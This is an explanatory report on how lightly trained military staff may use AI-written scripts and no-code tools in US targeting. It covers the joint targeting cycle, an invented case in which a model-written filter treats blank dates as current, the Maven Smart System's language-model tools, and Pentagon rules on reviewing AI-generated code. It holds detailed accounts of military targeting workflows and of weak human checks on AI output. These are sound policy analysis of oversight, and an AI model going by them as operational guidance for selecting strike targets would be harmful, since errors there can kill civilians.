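# AI-generated targeting scripts, lightly trained military staff and the oversight of their work

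## How a target is chosen, and what scripts and junior staff do in it

Targeting is the process by which a military force decides what to attack, with what, and in what order. Most of it happens at desks, where staff gather images and reports, keep files on sites, equipment and people, compare those files with what the commander wants, and send a short list to someone with the authority to order a strike. Software has helped with this for decades, and AI now makes it easy to add more. A person who has never written a program can describe a task in ordinary language, and a large language model (an AI model trained on very large amounts of text) will write the code. A targeting script is a small program that filters, ranks, matches or formats information about possible targets.

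The people at those desks are often junior, and some of them know little about programming, AI or targeting. Nobody has publicly traced a strike to a script that such a person made with AI. But language models have reached the targeting process. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that press reports place Anthropic's model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting software, during the war in Iran. To see what a faulty script could do there, one has to know the steps that lead from a satellite image to a strike.

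### From data to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the US military, set out the country's targeting process in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which a newer edition replaced in September 2024. The 2018 edition defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for attack or other action. A building is a target because of what the enemy does with it, so a building that has changed hands may no longer be one. NATO defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object or person against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations.

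The American cycle has six phases, and staff may work on several at once. It starts with guidance from the joint force commander, normally a general or admiral in charge of units from several services, on the objectives, the priorities and the limits on what units may hit. The intelligence directorate of the commander's staff then sets priorities for collection by satellites, aircraft and other sensors, and analysts study the results. They usually start with an enemy system such as air defence rather than a single building. They break the system into parts (radars, missile sites, fuel, command posts) and work out how much each part contributes and how easily an attack would put it out of action. Some of these measures are already nearly numbers, such as how long the enemy would need to repair a site, how much stock it holds in reserve, and how many days would pass before fighting units felt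 the loss.

When analysts identify a possible target, they open an electronic target folder on it, a set of web pages and links that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information. The object is now a nomination for further development. Analysts add the required data in stages, and an entry that meets the command's quality standard goes on a list of candidates. The underlying database restricts who can change its records. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), since superseded, let users with the right permissions create records in an open part of the database or propose changes elsewhere, but allowed only accounts with a designated producer's code to create, update or delete records in the controlled part. These restrictions do not prevent a script from reading the records and sorting them badly.

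Target vetting checks whether the intelligence about a proposed target is accurate, for example whether a supposed depot is a depot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made it optional because vetting every target would take analysts away from the riskiest cases. The commander asks for vetting where there is a high risk that analysts have mischaracterised a target, or where civilians may use it as well as soldiers. The intelligence agencies then give their view, including how uncertain the intelligence is. Their doubts do not block a strike, because the commander keeps the authority to order it and bears the risk.

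Target validation checks whether a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement and would serve the commander's objectives. A board or similar body carries it out, and military lawyers advise the commander and staff. Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. The board works largely from the target folder, so if the folder describes a military depot where there is now a market, the strike will look lawful. Validation is therefore unlikely to catch a factual mistake that vetting missed, or one that nobody sent for vetting.

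Approval begins with another round of nominations. The air, land, sea and special operations commands under the joint commander nominate the targets they want to engage in a given period, and staff merge these into one draft list in order of priority. A working group of staff officers reviews the targets. The deputy commander, the operations director or a subordinate commander normally chairs the coordination board above it. The draft may hold more targets than the available forces can engage, so staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The joint commander, or someone with delegated authority, then approves, changes or rejects the list. If the expected harm to civilians is high enough, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president. The Joint Chiefs rule out leaving any such decision to "a mechanistic or numeric process" alone.

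Orders then go out to the units that will carry out the strike. Their planners confirm that the target is at the location in the file and that hitting it still serves the objectives. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, these last steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions" for a target planned in advance, though they can lead to a change or a cancellation. After the strike, analysts estimate the damage, including unintended damage, and recommend whether to attack again.

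That is deliberate targeting, which is used when staff have time. When a target turns up unexpectedly, they run a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually inside the current 24-hour plan. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the file may contain less information. Validation happens in the same step as the choice of weapon. US Army brigades and divisions have their own sequence (decide, detect, deliver, assess). Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer who described it for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants doctrine to specify where in this sequence a human must step in, and he thinks the Army has not yet worked out how AI fits.

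*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, uses a fictional case to show how far the checks can shrink in the faster version. Software flags unusual traffic at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text whose machine translation contains the words "launching soon". A scoring system rates the phone's registered owner seven out of ten, the threshold for counting as a member of the enemy force. The analyst cannot read the dialect, the translator is off duty, and there are three minutes to review the evidence. The analyst looks at some of it, skips the rest and confirms the rating. An invented story cannot show how often anything like this happens, but it describes a plausible mechanism in which each tool's output becomes the next tool's input and one person vets the result by skimming the evidence.

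### Rank, and what "lightly trained" means

The Joint Chiefs assign most of these jobs by staff office and seldom by rank. In practice, enlisted analysts, civilians and junior officers do much of the work of collecting information, identifying targets and keeping the folders. Middle-ranking officers argue over the nominations, and commanders approve them. Specialists can hold a good deal of responsibility without high rank. Crifasi, for example, was a chief warrant officer, a technical expert ranked between the sergeants and the commissioned officers. The Modern War Institute lists targeting officer for the 82nd Airborne Division's artillery among his posts.

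It helps to distinguish the operator from the approver, whatever their ranks. The operator runs the tool and passes on its output. The approver is the commander or officer with authority to order or permit the strike, and may never see the script or know that one was used.

Training for the particular job matters more than age. For decades before language models existed, the US Army trained recruits barely out of school as intelligence and imagery analysts, who worked with paper maps, light tables and later spreadsheets. A twenty-year-old who has taken a sound course and has a sergeant checking her work may do the job more safely than a colonel who has never looked inside the software he relies on. A job that includes AI-written scripts needs three separate kinds of training.

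Lightly trained staff lack substantial training in at least one of three areas: targeting, the weaknesses of AI, and checking code. Without training in targeting, an operator may mistake the list of candidates for the list of validated targets, or overlook the conditions attached to a restricted target. Someone without training in the weaknesses of AI may not realise that a model fills in whatever the request left out, or that a fluent explanation of a script doesn't prove that the script works. Checking code means being able to read a script, or at least to think of inputs that might break it and try them. An experienced targeting officer can therefore be lightly trained, and so can a software engineer in uniform who has never seen a target folder.

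Some tasks in the cycle already require formal qualifications. Trained and certified staff normally estimate collateral damage, and a certified analyst measures the coordinates for a precision weapon, under the rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sorting and filtering records is ordinary office work by comparison, and staff are most likely to use a home-made script for it.

### What a script does, and what it is not

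The RUSI researchers list the jobs that AI-enabled tools do in current targeting systems: merging intelligence from many sources, spotting and tracking objects, drafting and comparing courses of action, displaying the results, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes. A script can do a small part of almost any of these jobs. It might remove duplicate reports during collection, copy details from a folder into a nomination form, pick out folders whose imagery is more than a year old so that someone can vet them again, check a draft list against the no-strike list, rank nominations by priority, or add up damage reports after a strike.

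None of this fires a weapon, and some of it makes mistakes less likely. A script can compare every nomination with the no-strike list each morning, without the lapses in attention that a person might have partway through a long list. But scripts also affect what people look at. When a script moves a nomination across the cut line, it probably changes whether that nomination gets an aircraft that day, although no person chose to move it.

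Public debate about military AI often lumps together very different kinds of output. The RUSI researchers want it to separate predictive, generative and agentic tools. For targeting scripts, a slightly different division is useful, based on how each output goes wrong and what a person would have to do to notice the error.

An image detector is a model trained on labelled pictures. It marks an object in a photograph or video and attaches a label such as "truck", usually with a confidence score. Its mistakes tend to depend on the details of each case, such as a shadow or an unusual vehicle, and Airwars names context and lighting among the causes. A reviewer can at least look at the same picture if there is time.

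A language model's answer is text, such as a summary, a translation or a recommendation. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Crifasi uses the word "destroy" to show what can go wrong. To a targeting officer, it means that the target cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission, which involves time as well as damage. Crifasi warned that a general-purpose model would not interpret the word this way unless someone trained it on doctrine. A current model can probably give the doctrinal meaning when asked, but if nobody asks, it may use the everyday meaning in an answer that still reads well. Checking the answer means going back to the documents behind it.

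When a model writes a script, it is involved only once. The script then applies the same rules to whatever data it receives, and anyone with a copy can run it. It can also be inspected in a way that many AI methods cannot. Crifasi cites a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that dismissed random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because they offered no way to justify their targeting solutions. He thinks this rules them out legally, since commanders answer for necessity and proportionality. Militaries may use such methods anyway, as Airwars gives random forests as an example of what they use to identify fighters from their social connections. A short script does well by this standard because every rule is written out, but that helps only if someone who can read the code does so. A no-code tool lets a person build an automated function without writing program code,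 but the rule can be just as wrong.

An agent is a model that carries out several steps itself. Given a goal, it might search a database, write a script, run it, get an error, fix the script, and hand over a finished draft nomination. A person may never see the scripts it used along the way. Checking an agent's work therefore depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model, script and person contributed to a decision. An agent can also combine the other kinds of output. It can feed a detector's labels into a script and then write up the script's results in confident prose, so a wrong sentence in the nomination may come from a detector mislabelling a shadow on a roof.

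### A blank date

In an invented case, an operator maintains 400 records of enemy sites. Each record has a name, location, description, priority and a field for the date someone last checked the site. Her chief wants a list of the sites with current information, meaning those checked in the past ninety days. She asks a language model for a script that selects the current records and sorts them by priority. She does not mention blank dates because she has not noticed any.

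Sixty of the records have no last-checked date. They came from an older database without that field, so they are among the oldest in the collection. The script calculates how many days ago each record was checked, but the model wrote it to treat an empty field as today's date. All sixty records therefore show zero days, which is under the limit of ninety, and pass. One of them describes a vehicle depot that the enemy left years ago, and traders now run a covered market in the building. The age of the old file gave some warning of the error, but the new list labels the record "current".

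The output looks normal. The script finished without an error message, because filling in a blank is a valid operation. The list has 260 rows, of which 200 belong there, and the columns line up. She asked for a short list, so the script prints only a status and leaves out the dates. Her chief recognises several sites near the top, and those happen to be right. She would have gone back to the script if it had crashed or printed nonsense, but the list looks plausible, so it goes on to the next desk.

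The later checks may not catch the mistake either. Vetting is optional, and staff have little reason to choose a site marked "current" for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before a strike, "especially if considerable time has passed since the target was validated". But staff who look for stale targets by date will miss this one, because the script has made it look new. Validation can confirm that a vehicle depot is a lawful target without establishing that the site is still a depot. A drone overhead might still show stalls and shoppers, if one is available and somebody is looking for them. Stale records are dangerous even without a script. The RUSI researchers think faulty historical data probably explains the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

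A clerk going through 400 records by hand would also make mistakes, but they would be scattered, and at some point she would probably stop at an empty field and ask somebody what it meant. The script treats all sixty blanks the same way, and will do so again tomorrow and in any other office that uses it. This one wrong rule has made 23 per cent of the list wrong, and the records it lets in are exactly those the staff know least about.

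A spot check can find the fault only if the operator opens the original records, because she can't see it in the output, however carefully she reads. If she checks the records for ten rows chosen at random, she has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one blank date. If there were twelve bad rows among the 200 good ones instead of sixty, the chance would be only about 45 per cent.

Any of the three kinds of training could have prevented this. Someone who knew targeting would have told the model that a missing date means nobody knows when the site was last checked, so the site must go to review. Someone who knew how AI models tend to behave would have asked what the script did with missing information. A good current model may well include this unprompted in a note under the code, but a hurried person does not read it. Someone used to checking code would have run the script on a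 made-up record with no date and looked at where the record ended up. That test takes a minute, and changing one rule moves all sixty records to review.

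## What system documents and demonstrations show about the tools and their users

The operator in the invented case asked a language model for code, but in the US military she might not have needed to, because the Maven Smart System comes with tools for building automated functions and assistants without programming. The Pentagon and Palantir, the American data-analysis company that makes the system, keep much about it secret, though both have shown parts of it in talks and videos. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on those talks and videos, along with press reports, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. The paper is detailed, but its account of the language-model tools relies heavily on Palantir's own descriptions.

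The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first and left after its employees protested. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began trying out Palantir's platform for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 used it to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukraine. All the US armed services now use it, and NATO bought a version in 2025.

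### From a yellow box to an order

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Such a system can draw on drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Before Maven, analysts looked these up on separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project in its early years, said they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the data on one map. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026.

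In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user goes from detection to strike on one screen. An image detector finds an object in live drone or satellite imagery, and a yellow box appears around it. The user selects the object as a target. The software finds aircraft and other weapons in the area, and a recommendation algorithm can rank them for the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same sensors. The map can also show friendly forces and civilian populations, but CSIS does not list either among the factors the user compares when choosing a weapon.

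One person does all of this in the demonstrations, including the approval. A real headquarters divides the work, and Palantir's list of baseline functions includes target management and deliberate planning, which presumably have screens for the lists and folders of the formal process. But CSIS mentions no point in the demonstrated sequence at which anybody vets the intelligence or asks a lawyer. It does mention "human validation", but in Maven the phrase refers to a person confirming the AI's label, for instance that the object in the box is a truck. Readers who know the doctrine could mistake this for target validation in the legal sense.

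Even the smaller check can become a reflex. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right every time. Kraus takes the remark as a sign that a person can stay in the process while doing less and less of the work.

Joining up the systems also removes most of the occasions people had to look at a record. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, complained in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, and copying by hand causes mistakes, but each transfer gave someone a reason to look at the record.

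### Functions and assistants without code

Large parts of Maven, such as data merging and damage assessment, are older than language models, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. Palantir added the language models through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The documents CSIS read describe three tools built on that platform. Maven Threads lets users upload their own documents and run one-off analyses on them. The other two, Maven Logic and Maven Agent Studio, are closer to making scripts.

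Palantir calls Maven Logic a "no-code development tool for building, testing, and releasing functions powered by LLMs" (large language models). A function takes an input, processes it and returns a result. If it filters or ranks information about possible targets, it is a targeting script. A language model takes part each time one of these functions runs, whereas in the blank-date case the model's part ended once it had written the script.

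Suppose the operator built a function that uses a model to check whether each of her 400 records is current. The model might flag a blank date in one record but miss it in the next because the description there sounded recent. Its errors would be more scattered than those of a fixed script, and changing one rule would not correct them all. A colleague could not find the fault by reading the function either, since the only written part of the check might be a short instruction. The function could also do better than the script, for example by flagging a free-text remark that traders had moved into the building, which a rule about dates would miss.

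The description of Maven Logic includes testing functions and releasing them, presumably for other people to use. CSIS does not report what a test must cover or who must approve a release.

Maven Agent Studio provides "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". The name suggests that users can build these assistants as well as talk to them. An assistant could find every depot not photographed since March by searching the records itself, without the operator seeing the search.

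In a 2023 Palantir demonstration video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, gets information and proposed courses of action, and carries parts of the plan forward from the same window. The scenario was invented, and the video showed functions that Palantir planned for the future. A March 2026 company blog post about connecting other firms' software to Maven includes an example in which detections from drone sensors go into Maven and then to an AI agent. The agent recommends what to do next based on those detections, so whoever reads its recommendations is two steps away from the image.

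Accounts differ on how much Anthropic's Claude, the language model used in Maven during the Iran war, contributed to target selection. According to Defense One, which draws on the journalist Shashank Joshi, Claude did not recommend targets directly but helped to coordinate Maven's other parts and made them easier to operate. The Washington Post's sources, as retold in Futurism's *Killer Claude*, described a system that gave precise coordinates for strikes and ranked the targets by importance. Both accounts can be true, since "the system" is Maven as a whole, and older components may have done the locating and ranking. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can do more than serve as an interface. He said they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action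 and find patterns across thousands of detections. Batir had worked on Maven, but he was describing what the models can do, and he left before the war.

It is unclear whether AI has written any of Maven's code. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in March 2026 that Claude "has a good use case on coding". CSIS infers that the government was at least considering AI-written code, and finds that Palantir's description of Maven Logic is consistent with this but does not prove it. The inference is modest, because by 2026 it would have been odd for a large software project not to consider using AI-written code.

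### The models in use now

Claude powered Maven's language tools until 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that a district judge ruled against the designation in August 2026. A month later, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

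In mid-March Stanley said the military would not begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in Iran for more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That same week a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes that his service would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. In September Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they liked better than Claude, and xAI's Grok, which they found faster than either.

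In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list of models for the Pentagon as a whole, including Google's and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, also reports his remark that the people who build AI applications choose the models. So two offices could give the same instruction to different models and get different results, and anyone reconstructing a decision afterwards would need to know which model each office had chosen.

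Sankar said that the replacement had no operational impact. His company sells the system, and someone at his level could easily miss a change in how often a function fails. According to Scientific American, every model fails in its own ways. An operator who had learned over several months where Claude tended to go wrong would have to start again with ChatGPT. She would also have to retest any function she had built on Claude, because her earlier tests were of a different model.

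### Who the users are

The number of Maven users has grown quickly. In 2024 a five-year contract was meant to bring the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000. Palantir claimed that the number was doubling every six months, so CSIS inferred that there were roughly 80,000 users at the time of writing, about a year later.

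James Mazol, a Pentagon deputy under secretary, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The CSIS estimate fits these figures well. Starting from 20,000 users in May 2025, a doubling every six months gives almost exactly 50,000 by January 2026 and about 127,000 by September. The September figure may be somewhat too high, depending on how far the real number exceeded 100,000. Mazol linked the growth to the war in Iran and said the Pentagon was extending Maven to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau.

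If his figures of 50,000 users in January and twice as many in September are right, at least half of the September users had been on the system for less than nine months. They may have known targeting or programming well, but they were new to Maven, and some presumably started using it in the middle of a war. The figures don't show how many users work on targets, since people also use Maven for logistics and personnel records.

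Neither Mazol nor CSIS breaks the total down by rank, age or training, so the evidence on who the users are is scattered. The photograph with the Janes report shows one mid-ranking user, a National Guard captain, at a Maven screen. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, gave a better indication in an interview for DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*. He said that two years earlier perhaps only corps headquarters and above had used some of these systems, but that use had since spread down to platoons in some cases. A platoon is a few dozen soldiers, usually led by a lieutenant in a first command. However, Garciga was speaking of several systems together, including an Army data platform called Vantage, so his remark does not establish that platoons use Maven, let alone for targeting.

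In June 2026 the Pentagon also announced a "War Force" of young recruits from outside who will serve for two years and help put AI into use (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). The announcement promised them access to "policymaking and national-scale impact", which sounds more like work in the Pentagon than in a targeting cell. Recruits with a technical background would probably be able to check code, but few would know much about targeting. Because recruits will serve for only two years, a tool could stay in use after the person who built it has left, and the next user may have nobody to ask what it does with a blank field.

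### What soldiers have built

The 319th Intelligence and Electronic Warfare Battalion, part of the 82nd Airborne Division in North Carolina, has the best-documented tools that soldiers have made for themselves in Maven. The division must be able to send troops anywhere in the world within 18 hours, so its commanders always need to know which people and equipment are ready. The battalion's tools gather information on personnel, equipment and property into a "live snapshot". Soldiers have used them since October 2025, and the battalion's parent brigade has begun to adopt them.

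Warrant Officer Charles Davis, the battalion's chief maintenance officer, built several of them. He had never used these systems before 2025. He told DefenseScoop that he started making tools after he came across Maven and saw what it could do, because "no one told me I couldn't". He seems to be the kind of user the Army hopes for, someone who knew the job, was tired of doing it by hand and found a better way. The tools did staff work, not targeting, although they came from an intelligence battalion and run on the platform that other units use to find targets. DefenseScoop does not report which of Maven's components Davis used, or whether a language model wrote any of the code.

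His case does show how easily someone can turn an idea into a working tool in Maven. He was new to the software and began without asking for permission. Anyone who wanted to sort target records the same way would also need access to them.

Garciga compares the Army's approach to a playground with a fence and cameras. He thinks soldiers should be free to experiment as long as the Army protects its data. He admitted that people sometimes do things they shouldn't, such as attempting "maybe an intelligence-type function in a platform that's not ready to do that". He said the technical safeguards "usually catch those", and after that it becomes a matter of training. He gave no numbers, and the Army has little way to count the attempts its safeguards miss.

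In 2026 the Army took VECTOR, another soldier-made tool, offline for a compliance review. It was presented as a way for troops to prepare for promotion boards using past promotion data, but officials said it did not have access to the sensitive historical data mentioned in its description. Garciga called such a review standard practice for new tools. A wrong description is still a serious fault, because it misleads users who cannot inspect the code. A soldier who relied on VECTOR might have prepared badly for a board, while someone who relied on a targeting tool with the same fault could believe it had checked a no-strike list that it could not access.

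Far more people can use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for commercial language models. The department announced it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, first with Google's Gemini and since August 2026 also with ChatGPT and Grok, according to Vincent. Users of the ChatGPT version can make "custom GPTs", chatbots with saved instructions and files, for recurring tasks such as travel forms. The portal accepts sensitive information but nothing classified, which should keep most target intelligence out of it.

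GenAI.mil also has a tool for building agents, called Agent Designer. Vincent's reports on the portal do not include a count of the agents that staff have made with it, and a count would include agents that people built in a training course and never opened again. In July 2026 a task force from the Pentagon's AI office taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents. Yet an official with access to the portal told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents." The task force and the official may have meant different things by the word. The official also complained that other programs could not connect to the portal and that it could not work inside an email inbox, so the official probably meant an agent that acts on other systems, which a chatbot with saved instructions cannot do.

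Another official in the same article had told the team not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make them learn, and it may well do so. But it also gives junior staff a reason to use a model even where reading the records carefully would work better.

### No documented case in live targeting

No public source records a junior member of staff using an AI-written script in live targeting. Davis made his own tools, but for staff work. The officer who kept pressing "accept" was working on targets, but he was reviewing detections and had not built anything. Garciga's remark about intelligence functions on the wrong platform comes closest, but it includes no date, rank or unit, and no mention of who or what wrote the code.

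Secrecy makes the absence of documented cases hard to interpret. Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, as Kraus notes, and its budget is classified. A unit would have little reason to announce that it had used an AI-generated targeting script successfully, and even less to announce that one had failed. Officials are openly proud, however, that users adapt the software. According to Harper, Stanley said in September 2026, speaking about a wartime targeting system, that the military's operational staff "reconstruct" the processes his office sends them in order to improve them. It would be surprising if nobody had ever used a language model for this, but that expectation is not evidence that anyone has.

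A log of the functions people have built in Maven Logic would resolve much of this if it recorded who made each one, which model it used, who tested it and which target lists it was used on. Palantir or the Pentagon may well keep such a log, but neither has published anything like it.

Error rates are just as hard to find. Kraus reports that the AI's detections were wrong more than half the time in Maven's early deployments. Those deployments were years ago and used drone video and much weaker models, so the figure is a poor guide to the current system. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rate to support this. No error rates are public for the functions and assistants that users build themselves. Demonstrations help little because the presenter chooses the data, and someone selling a system is unlikely to choose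 records with missing dates.

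## What the written rules require for AI-written code, training and review

A new rule on AI-written code took effect across the Pentagon on 8 September 2026. It is part of the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which covers how the department makes, buys and manages software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) explains that "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. The instruction binds the armed services, the combatant commands and every other part of the department. However, it seems to be written for software teams, and an analyst who asks a language model for a script may not think of herself as developing software.

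### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input". A developer has to assume that it may be wrong until somebody has checked it, however tidy it looks. Programmers treat data from outside a program in a similar way, and have the program check the data before using them.

All AI-written code, explicitly including scripts, must go through "the same or similar" review and security testing as code that people write by hand. Before a team adds the code to its codebase (the body of code it maintains), someone must check it for security holes, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs and licensing problems. The blank-date rule in the invented case is a logical error, so a reviewer who followed the instruction would at least have been looking for that kind of mistake.

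Each part of the department must also match its reviews to the risk. At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". The glossary does not define "safety-critical", which engineers commonly use for things like flight controls, where a fault can injure someone directly. A filter on a list of depots can also get people killed, but only after several other people have acted on the list. There is a good case for calling the blank-date script safety-critical, since it put a covered market on a list of possible targets. A busy unit could easily read the term more narrowly and skip the formal approval.

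Developers and development teams remain "fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code they generate or modify with AI. Using AI does not absolve the government either. The passage contains no penalty and does not cover the approver, who may act on the output without knowing that a script produced it.

Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. This is useful in a system like Maven, where the available models changed during 2026. But the instruction does not require teams to keep the prompts. In the blank-date case, an investigator would need the prompt most, because it would show that the operator never mentioned blank dates. The record also does not have to link a script to the target lists it produced. Approved AI services must allow designated authorities to audit and monitor their use, so a log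 of prompts may exist anyway.

The requirements are stricter for software that uses AI while it runs. For each "AI-enabled capability", the department's components must work out the risks, set measurable benchmarks, confirm satisfactory results before deployment, and keep monitoring performance in operation. These requirements would presumably cover a Maven Logic function that calls a language model every time it runs, and the monitoring ought to reveal any rise in its error rate after a change of model. An ordinary script that a model wrote once does not obviously need benchmarks, although its mistakes can last just as long.

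The training duty is narrow. "Appropriate members of development teams" must learn about common vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, how to write prompts that produce secure code, and the risks to intellectual property. The instruction sets no minimum hours and requires no test. A course on these topics would help someone avoid leaving a password in a script, but it might not cover missing data at all.

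### Whether an analyst's script counts as software

The instruction's definition of software includes programs made up of "a series of instructions, rules, routines, or statements" that cause a computer to perform a specific operation. The definition sets no minimum length or lifespan and applies regardless of the author's job, so a twenty-line script that an analyst runs once and deletes is software.

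A function built in a no-code tool almost certainly counts too. The procedures expressly extend to "low/no-code platforms", and the person who builds the function is giving the computer rules to follow. The hardest case is a function whose only written part is an English sentence telling a language model what to do. That sentence makes the computer perform an operation, and it would be odd to cover the platform but not what people build on it, though a lawyer could argue that a sentence is not a computer program.

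The instruction excludes software developed with certain research and prototype funds until the software goes into operational use. For example, a tool from a funded experiment could be exempt until a unit used it on real targets. Components can also request exceptions through an internal website.

In practice, the timing of the review leaves a larger gap. The rules explicitly require a search for logical errors before code joins a codebase, but a script in an analyst's own folder may never join one. The more general requirement, that AI-written code get "the same or similar" review as hand-written code, applies whether or not the code joins a codebase. But someone in an office that has never reviewed its analysts' own spreadsheet formulas and macros may conclude that AI-written scripts need no review either.

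That conclusion is probably wrong, because the same sentence refers to security requirements for nearly everything the department develops or operates. Those requirements include machine-readable evidence of what the software contains, how it was built and how secure it is. A software team with automated tools can produce this evidence routinely, but an analyst who needs a sorted list before a meeting can't, and she may find it easier to decide that her script isn't really software. A short checklist for small scripts might do more good than a rule that analysts like her can't follow.

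It is also unclear whether she is a "developer", another term the glossary does not define. In ordinary usage, anyone who produces code could be one, which would make her accountable for the script. But a targeting cell is not normally a development team, so the training duty may not cover her. She could therefore be accountable for the script without any right to training in how to check it. The instruction leaves the under secretary for intelligence and security to guide how it applies to defence intelligence, and that guidance could settle the point for target analysts.

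### The Army's low-code memo and the Pentagon's coding guidance

Under the U.S. Army's *Army Low-Code/No-Code Development Guidance* (2025), an official instead certifies a platform's security once, and every application built there inherits the approval, so units do not need a separate authorisation for each one. Leonel Garciga, the information chief who compared the Army's policy to a fenced playground, signed the memo in July 2025.

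This makes sense for security, because if the platform controls who can see which data, a small application inside it should not be able to get round those controls. But approving the platform does not show that an application's logic is right, and a secure platform will still run the faulty blank-date rule.

The memo makes each application's owner responsible for maintaining it, governing it and managing access to its data. The platform's owner must regularly assess security, including by reviewing configuration and code, and provide training in the platform's skills. The memo doesn't require anyone to check whether an individual application gives correct answers. The platform's owner also sends the U.S. Army quarterly reports with measures of deployment speed, user adoption and reductions in cybersecurity incidents, and a unit could do well on all of these even if its tool sorted records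 wrongly.

The memo gives Army-wide guidance on creating, using and governing low-code and no-code platforms. As background, it cites hundreds of business systems that mostly handle routine transactions and says such tools could streamline several of their functions, though it also mentions "mission areas". The approved platforms include the Army Intelligence Data Platform and the Microsoft 365 software on every Army user's computer. The list does not name Maven, so the memo may not govern functions built in Maven Logic. Instruction 8430.01 is newer and also binds the Army, but its code review is hard to apply to tools designed to hide the code. A reviewer would instead have to test the application with awkward records, and neither document specifies such a test.

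The Department of Defense's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, an undated draft on a Pentagon website, is much stricter about weapons. It says software "tied to life, safety, kinetic effects, or weapons systems" must follow certified procedures. (Kinetic effects are physical ones, such as the damage from a bomb.) Generative AI may help people review logs or documentation for such software but should not write its executable logic. A script that ranks nominations for air strikes is arguably tied to kinetic effects, in which case the draft advises against having a model write it.

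Instruction 8430.01 is more permissive. It encourages teams to adopt AI in "mission-critical software development contexts", with human approval for the most sensitive changes. The instruction is binding and the draft is only advice, so an analyst who asks an approved model for a targeting script does not break a Pentagon-wide rule just by asking. Some of the draft's caution may be out of date, because its examples include GPT-4 and Code Llama, models from 2023, and current models write far better code. But even a very good model cannot explain why an old database has empty fields unless someone supplies the reason or the model can find it.

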